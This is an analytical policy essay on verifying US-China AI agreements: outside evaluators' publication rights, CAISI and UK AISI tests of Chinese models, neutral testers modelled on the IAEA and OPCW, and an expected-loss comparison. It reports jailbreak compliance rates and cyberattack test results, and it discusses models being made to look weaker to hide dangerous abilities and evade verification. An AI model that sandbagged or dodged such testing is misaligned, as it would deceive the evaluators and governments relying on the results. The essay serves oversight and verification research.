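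*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Anthropic keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports, but it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts. Stan also describes a contract, already used at some laboratories, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

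For its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI agents, wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR says they had no editorial control over the public report. A company can still make a critical judgement less convincing by withholding the evidence behind it.

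Two states could similarly agree that testers may announce a breach freely but need permission to publish the transcript. However, the evidence of a breach may itself be secret. A person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that what laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information about a model's risks. Daley calls this problem a lack of filterability, and here it arises even between a company and an evaluator it chose.

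States have less need than companies for a public report. Independent evaluators publish partly so that customers and voters can judge a developer's claims. A treaty could restrict the results to a small group of officials, as many arms control agreements do with inspection data. That would leak fewer secrets, but a government could more easily ignore a result it disliked, since the public would not know about it.

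### Testing a rival's models without asking

The United States already tests its main rival's models regularly. It can do this because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. The table lists the main published tests. The September 2025 findings come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

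| Model and date of report | Ability compared with American models | Safeguards and other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, still behind leading American models | Matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
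| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind overall | – |
| GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Refused none of ten tasks that involved building software exploits |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with UK AISI | Significantly below the best models at cyberattacks, but above GLM-5.2 | Did not refuse to attempt cyberattacks |

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not recognise the tester or substitute a better-behaved model. CAISI first checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's own results. Answers obtained this way may differ from those ordinary users get, particularly in tests of safeguards, because a company can add filters to its own service.

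As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 did not support the developer's claims. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's. On a private software test that the developer could not have prepared for, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Private tests also matter for checking compliance with a red line, although a state hiding a dangerous ability would want its model to look worse, not better.

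Although CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights, it did not run the most thorough test. It left the model's trained refusals in place, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Its biology test measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gave useless instructions could therefore do badly on this test without violating a ban on giving effective help with a biological weapon.

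These choices make sense for a comparison of commercial models. They also show that a treaty test requires more than access. With the same weights, CAISI could remove the refusals and have experts check the answers, and it may do so in unpublished work.

Results can also vary between tests of the same model. In its July report, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The joint assessment two weeks later scored it at 24%. The difference is small, but it could decide whether a model passed if a treaty set the limit at 22%. Two states would need to agree on the software, number of attempts and margin of error, as well as the questions.

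A related difficulty is that a model can fall well short of a red line based on average performance but cross one based on any successful attack, as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows. The testers asked the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

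Asia Society says that CAISI's expertise makes it indispensable to talks with China, but that its link to "sometimes politicized" assessments of Chinese models makes it an awkward partner. The Commerce Secretary boasted of American dominance in the announcement of the first DeepSeek report, which supports this criticism.

The technical findings look more even-handed than the announcement. In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026, it published a finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance rather than choosing them by their results.

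British tests offer a partial check on CAISI's results. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's cyber tests gave a result within that range for GLM-5.2, which matched a model released four months earlier. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, but that estimate covers a wider range of subjects. The two institutes cooperate closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a Chinese tester would be.

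Political pressure may affect which results the public sees. According to Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order. CAISI still published its reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. Whatever the reason, Beijing could reasonably ask whether an American tester would be as free to publish a result that embarrassed Washington.

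Even a tester with the full weights may miss something. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committee is urging Americans to be more cautious about using these models, but its warning also applies to verification. If American testers are unsure what an openly published model might do, they have more reason to doubt a closed one they can only query.

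### The US-China talks of 2026

None of these tests resulted from an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the American government changed. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, because the diplomats and security officials who ran the dialogue lacked both the technical capacity and the authority to deal with frontier models. Later in 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

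The talks resumed after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and the two countries agreed to start a new government dialogue. The two sides argued over distillation at the July talks in Chengdu. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

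On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also described the alert channel as a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents. His remark about best practices was the closest the public record of the talks came to the subject of testing, but it concerned methods, and he did not propose that either country test the other's models.

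If the United States and China exchange testing methods, American officials might explain how they check whether a model can help with a pathogen, and Chinese officials might use the same procedure at home. Neither would see the other's model or be able to confirm the other's results. The security cost is therefore much lower than when each country tests the other's models, though not zero. But the exchange would do little to raise the chance of detecting a violation, which Coe and Vaynman call τ, so it could not support a binding limit by itself.

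Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders gathered on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no agreement on access to models. A rival could not verify the military promise by testing a commercial model, because the promise concerns how armed forces use AI, not what a model can do. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

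Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that talks without inspections can still be worthwhile. Under his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks of its own models for its own security, whatever the other does. Talks would help both do this better and give each some idea of the other's precautions. Without any such information, he argues, leaders will assume that their rival is ignoring safety to win, which makes them more likely to do the same.

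He accepts that some tests for dangerous abilities would also help a state build those abilities, and suggests weighing that risk against the gain in safety. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth giving to an adversary. Where the details are too risky to share, officials could discuss general approaches to testing. He also expects both sides to benefit, because Chinese researchers may well find the next important method and China has more experience regulating AI.

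Sheehan does not ask either side to trust the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a risk, American officials can ask detailed questions and judge whether they have thought seriously about it. The answers would be useful intelligence but far from verification, because an official can understand a danger and still conceal it. If Asia Society is right about the gap between expertise and authority, the people who give the best answers may also have little influence over what their country's developers do.

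The approach should work best for risks that each country already wants to avoid, such as terrorists using a model to make a pathogen. Each country then has a reason to use a better test even if it cannot check whether the other uses it. Asia Society also thinks that biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subjects for early technical exchange. Cyber abilities are harder to cooperate on, partly because the United States accuses China of attacking US infrastructure.

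Sheehan treats binding agreements as a possible bonus and admits that his approach might not be enough. He opposes using the talks to offer China looser American chip controls in exchange for safety measures, because a government that adopted such measures only as a concession would probably carry them out badly. Washington has so far offered no such trade. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

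## Whether a neutral tester removes the problem

Washington and Beijing have discussed exchanging testing methods, but neither has publicly offered to let the other test its closed models. A tester belonging to neither side might make such a test acceptable. It would receive access to both sides' models, run the agreed tests and tell each government only the agreed result, such as a pass or a fail. Neither government's own testers would prompt the other's model or read its answers.

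A neutral tester could, in theory, resolve the transparency-security trade-off. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections are dangerous because the state that looks for cheating can also exploit what it sees. In the worked example, the leading state could tolerate access only up to level 3, while its rival needed level 5 to be confident of catching a breach. A neutral tester could have level 5 access and tell the rival only the result. But both governments would have to trust the tester to keep their secrets and to judge the models correctly.

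### Who the tester could be

The most familiar precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would develop safeguard standards and conduct inspections. It would grow out of the network of national AI institutes and the international AI summits. Inspections would come late, since the IAEA did not agree on a model for its own until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

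The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI backed a global AI body that would include China. The United States would lead it, so Beijing could hardly regard it as neutral. The UN has no testers, but it has a better claim to neutrality. The first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states to Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

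National institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI do have testers. However, the American institute announced in 2024 that it planned to lead their international network, and China was not a founding member. Each institute could instead test only its own country's models. Harack and colleagues describe *indirect verification*, in which an international body checks how well each country applies agreed standards to its own industry, as happens in civil aviation. No foreigner would need access to a country's frontier models, but each rival would have to trust the other's institute to test honestly.

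Among third states, Singapore has done the most. Its AI safety institute ran one of the two sets of secret questions in the sealed test of Google's Gemini model. In May 2026 Singapore also hosted a meeting that produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, all writing as individuals. The paper calls for test facilities where evaluators cannot reach a model's weights and developers cannot find out the exact tests. According to the paper, this is possible, but engineers still have to build efficient systems and work out how much access each test needs. Switzerland has so far provided a venue, with Geneva hosting the first official US-China talks on AI in 2024 and the UN dialogue.

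Private evaluators such as METR have the skills to run the tests, and METR has already handled confidential evidence from several competing companies at once. But METR is American and depends on developers for access, and some developers have sought control over what evaluators publish. Beijing would probably want a Chinese evaluator to take part on equal terms, which would make the testing joint rather than neutral.

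A joint secretariat staffed by both rivals is shared rather than neutral. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar, an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The START treaties had commissions of American and Russian diplomats, officers and technical experts, which met in confidence and decided by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first treaty's commission settled disputes. But a joint body stops working when either side stays away. When the State Department accused Russia of violating New START in January 2023, that treaty's commission had not met since October 2021.

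### Inspectors of nuclear plants and chemical factories

The IAEA's standard agreement requires the agency to ask for only the minimum information it needs and forbids it to pass what it learns to any state. If a government considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, it can keep the drawings on its own premises and have inspectors study them there. The government can also object to a named inspector, and the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's Board of Governors considers the matter.

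These rules would suit AI testing well. If two rivals tested each other's models directly, a right to refuse inspectors could block every test, because all the inspectors would come from the same hostile state. A neutral body can replace a refused inspector with one from another country.

However, the secrecy rule allows the agency to give specific information to its Board, made up of 35 governments, when the Board needs it. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. An AI agency designed this way would almost certainly give seats to the United States and China. Each would then be entitled to some details of a suspected breach by the other, at the time when those details were most sensitive.

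The IAEA is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Its standard agreement covers peaceful nuclear activities in states that have given up nuclear weapons. When Washington and Moscow limited their missiles, each sent its own inspectors. Frontier models are commercial products, like power reactors, but the two governments increasingly treat them like weapons.

Chemical inspectors have gone further in making a neutral result checkable. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, often has to rely on laboratories in its member states. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* explains that inspectors divide each sample into eight parts. They give one to the inspected state, use two on the spot and keep five in case they need outside analysis. At least two independent laboratories then examine the sample.

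The OPCW recodes the samples before distributing them, and slides by Atas show that laboratories also receive control and blank samples. A laboratory that wanted to protect or incriminate a state would therefore struggle to tell which result to falsify. The inspected state can also test its own part of the sample and challenge the finding. Laboratories must keep proving their competence by earning three A grades, or two As and a B, in their last three proficiency tests (OPCW, 2024).

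Proficiency tests would transfer easily to AI, since the two rivals could plant abilities in open models and check whether a candidate tester found them. Dividing a chemical sample into eighths limits how much of the chemical each part contains, but this would not transfer to AI because every copy of a model is the whole model. Blinding would work only partly, because experts could recognise a frontier model by its style and level of ability even under a new code.

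Even with these precautions, states do not fully trust the OPCW with their secrets. Some companies insist on a restricted analysis to protect their trade secrets, which the OPCW acknowledges may prevent chemists from identifying everything in the sample. The US Senate went further when it approved the convention, barring any sample taken in the United States from leaving the country for analysis. The OPCW sends samples to outside laboratories to make its results more credible. If the Senate would not let chemical samples go abroad, it is unlikely to let the weights of a frontier model leave the country.

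### American intelligence and the inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began searching for Iraq's banned weapons in 1991. Iraq was hiding evidence, and the commission had no intelligence service of its own. Its first head, Rolf Ekeus, therefore accepted help from American agencies, according to a Boston Globe report on the Global Policy Forum's site. The same equipment and people could also collect information that interested Washington for other reasons, at a time when it wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown.

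In January 1999, newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials acknowledged receiving information from the inspectors but called it a by-product of their work. The officials denied working with UNSCOM to help overthrow Saddam. Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, denied letting the Americans take charge of a UN intelligence operation.

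CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* describes a more serious report that followed in March, in which the Washington Post wrote that American agents posing as UN inspectors had spied on the Iraqi military for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether UNSCOM had known. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes this operation from American interception of Iraqi radio signals, which the administration had already confirmed. The operation reported in March sought information unrelated to banned weapons. Butler, Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan denied knowing about it.

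Much of this came from unnamed officials who had reasons to blame one another, so the details remain uncertain. If the March report was right, the head of a neutral body could vouch for that body in good faith and still be wrong.

The intelligence may not have been very valuable. An American official told Time that it had "helped us only moderately". But the reports of spying seriously damaged the commission. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) described officials and diplomats who doubted that the inspection system would survive, and the Arms Control Association thought the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, but the reports made it harder to send them back.

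A neutral AI tester could come to depend on the rival states' experts in the same way. The people who know best how to bring out a model's hidden abilities work for American and Chinese developers, their governments or organisations close to them. If the tester borrowed a team from the US government's CAISI to examine a Chinese model, Beijing would have good reason to fear that the team would spy for Washington, as happened with UN weapons inspections in Iraq. The tester could hire its own staff and train them on open models, but building up the expertise would take years, and it would still need to recruit people, probably from the same organisations.

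### What a third party removes and what it adds

A neutral tester removes the rival's direct access to the model. The rival's engineers would not see the model's answers, word probabilities or internals, and could not train their own model on them. Nor could they use a helpful-only version to look for flaws in a foreign power grid. The rival would gain some protection too, because the developer would no longer log questions its engineers had written. If the two governments agreed to keep the results confidential, neither could easily use them to publicly claim superiority.

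A neutral tester's results still give a government information about its rival. If the rival's model fails a test of hacking ability, the government learns that the rival has a model capable of serious attacks. A pass means that the rival has not yet reached that level or has hidden the ability well. A neutral tester also has no special way to find undeclared models. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA inspected after that.

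The main new danger is theft. A tester with full access to both sides would hold two frontier models and two sets of test questions, some of them drawn from classified knowledge of weapons. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade verification. A state with that budget could also attack the tester, and so could a third country outside the deal. A break-in would be harder to punish than misconduct in a direct test, because the victim might not know which government was responsible.

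The country hosting the tester would be another weak point. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre in a third country, which both rivals would inspect and guard. Normally, nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. But the host could seize the building by force, so each rival might reserve the right to erase or destroy everything in it that can store data. Harack and colleagues also suggest using several sites in different countries, so that no single host could threaten a shutdown to win concessions.

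A state that expected to fail the test could abuse its right to erase the machines by destroying the evidence first, so the agreement would need a rule for erased tests. Counting them as failures would deter abuse but also punish a state that had reacted to a real attack, so an immediate second test at another site seems fairer.

Staff are harder to secure than machines, because nobody can erase what a person remembers. Harack and colleagues consider barring human assessors who see sensitive material from working for any state or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, assessors might have to live and work for years in places cut off from outside communication, which Harack and colleagues think unworkable in most cases. The employment ban would not stop a government from bribing an assessor or threatening the assessor's family.

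The tester would also need chips and money. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. American firms design most of them, and the US government controls their export. China would want assurance that the machines contained no American backdoor, and the United States could threaten to cut off replacements. If the rivals paid for the tester, either could also threaten its budget. A wealthy host could pay instead, but that would give the host more influence.

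American law could be an obstacle even before the tester opened. The tester's foreign staff would need an exemption from orders like the one on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Washington must not be able to withdraw that exemption at will.

### A comparison of expected losses

The arithmetic below uses illustrative numbers to show when the new dangers outweigh the old ones. Losing its model's weights does the tested state 100 units of harm. If the rival learns the model's methods and weaknesses, or uses the model, the harm is 10. Failing to notice a breach by the other side does 20 units of harm, and the information in the result does 1.

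In direct testing, the rival's testers query the model on the developer's servers. A neutral tester with full access keeps a copy of each model and reads the answers. The operator of a sealed facility maintains the building and machines but cannot read the weights, questions or answers, so it is less likely to leak anything. However, a sealed test allows no follow-up questions and so misses more breaches. The theft percentages show how much the test adds to the existing risk of theft.

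| Arrangement (illustrative numbers) | Weights stolen | Rival learns from the model or uses it | Breach missed | Result itself | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct testing | 1% × 100 = 1 | 90% × 10 = 9 | 15% × 20 = 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Neutral tester with full access | 5% × 100 = 5 | 20% × 10 = 2 | 15% × 20 = 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Neutral operator of a sealed facility | 2% × 100 = 2 | 0 | 30% × 20 = 6 | 1 | 9 |

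On these numbers, the sealed facility is the best option and direct testing the worst. The order depends mainly on the chance of theft. If *q* is that chance for the tester with full access and *s* is the chance for the sealed facility, their expected losses are

6 + 100*q* and 7 + 100*s*

Direct testing is better than the full-access tester when *q* is above 8%, and better than the sealed facility when *s* is above 7%. If *q* were 10% and *s* were 8%, the loss would be 16 with the full-access tester, 15 with the sealed facility and 14 with direct testing, so direct testing would go from the worst option to the best.

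Nobody knows the true values. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that there is no publicly known robust solution to the security problems of a neutral one. The sealed facility relies partly on confidential computing, the chip feature used for sealed tests. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks this feature is unlikely to withstand attacks from every state. Given the 2025 attacks on enclaves, 2% looks optimistic unless both rivals guard the machines.

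But poor security at the developer also reduces the risk that a neutral tester adds. If the rival has a probability *p* of stealing the weights from the developer, and the two thefts are independent, a second copy adds only (1 − *p*) times the chance of a theft from the tester. With *p* at 50%, a tester with a 10% chance of losing the weights adds 5 percentage points, which is the figure in the table. A state with poor security would still do better to fix it before sharing its models.

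The neutral tester's skill also matters. If it lacked good experts and missed half of all breaches, its expected loss would rise from 11 to 18, the same increase as if the chance of theft rose by seven percentage points. A secure but inexpert tester could therefore still be the worst choice.

The neutral tester could query each model on the developer's own servers instead of holding the weights. The risk of theft would then fall to 1% and the total to 7, lower than any figure in the table. The developer could secretly substitute a weaker model or read the questions, as it could in a direct test, but this arrangement would still be better than the sealed facility as long as the chance of missing a breach stayed below 25%. It looks like the most promising option for a first agreement, provided the tester can independently check which model it is querying.

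The two countries might also rank the options differently. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses little more by exposing that model to a tester, so the first two columns barely matter. Direct testing and the full-access tester then both come to 4, and the sealed facility to 7. A state with mostly open models would want the most thorough test of its rival, while a state with closed models would want the most secretive test. China is now roughly in the first position and the United States in the second, except for the models that Chinese developers have not released.

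### Whether either government would accept the result

Suppose a neutral tester tells Beijing only that an American model has passed. If the test catches 80% of breaches and Beijing thinks there is a one in four chance that Washington has corrupted the tester, then Beijing would put the chance of a breach being reported at 80% × 75%, or 60%. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the neutral tester raises *M*, the openness that the tested state can bear. But the rival trusts the tester's findings less than its own, so the tests may no longer reach *m*, the minimum needed to deter cheating.

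The arrangement works only if the first effect outweighs the second. A 60% chance of detection might well be enough for a red line on biological weapons, but probably not for one on hacking, where both states have more to gain by cheating.

A neutral finding also does not settle a political argument. The IAEA reported that Iran was keeping its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018. The Trump administration objected mainly to what the deal left out, such as missiles, but critics also doubted that inspectors could detect secret nuclear work. An AI tester would face the same doubt whenever a model passed, because the rival could always suspect that the real model was hidden elsewhere.

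After a failed result, the accused state would demand the evidence, but a tester that had promised to reveal only the result could not publish it. The IAEA can refer a case to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can both veto action there. Each government would have to decide for itself whether to act, and justify its decision at home by relying on a tester whose work it had not seen.

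Neither state is likely to give up its own checks. The agreement by Scher and colleagues includes joint institutions but also explicitly supports independent efforts by the United States and China to verify compliance. A state that can form its own view from satellites, spies or purchases of the public version of a model needs to trust the tester less. The neutral tester's result would then be one piece of evidence among several, a more modest but more realistic role than the proposal usually suggests.

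The rivals could also check the tester without seeing each other's secrets. Each could submit disguised models whose abilities it already knew, without warning, and count how many the tester judged correctly, much as the OPCW tests its laboratories. Two teams from different countries could also test each model separately. A disagreement between them would reveal an error or a bribe, but not which team was at fault.

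When results are disputed, Harack and colleagues would let human assessors into the neutral data centre. The model's owner would agree in advance to what the assessors could see. For each judgement, the assessors would send both states only a yes or a no, which could be done with a flag that observers watch from far outside the building. This would limit what an assessor could leak during the work, but it would not give an accused government the evidence to judge whether the assessor was right.

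Because a third party that everyone trusts is hard to find, the UN Scientific Advisory Board sees reason to rely on hardware instead. Some Chinese scholars favour a similar course. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* calls for replicable third-party tests and cryptographic proofs, so that cooperation can start with less political trust. This is one scholar's view, not Beijing's policy. A replicable test would address the main weakness of a neutral tester, because a second body could repeat it.

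The verification hardware is not ready to take over. In the UN brief, the most optimistic expert estimate is two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it can't be done. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes pilot systems and a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment and publishes its findings, including the failures. Amodo builds such equipment and has an interest in the field's success, but publishing failures is the right way to earn the trust of two suspicious governments.

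Until such systems mature, a neutral tester would have to earn that trust through its record. The two governments could let it begin with models whose weights are already public, where a leak would do little harm and either government could repeat the tests itself. If its results held up, they could give it access to closed models on the developers' own servers. They would have much less reason to send it those models' weights.
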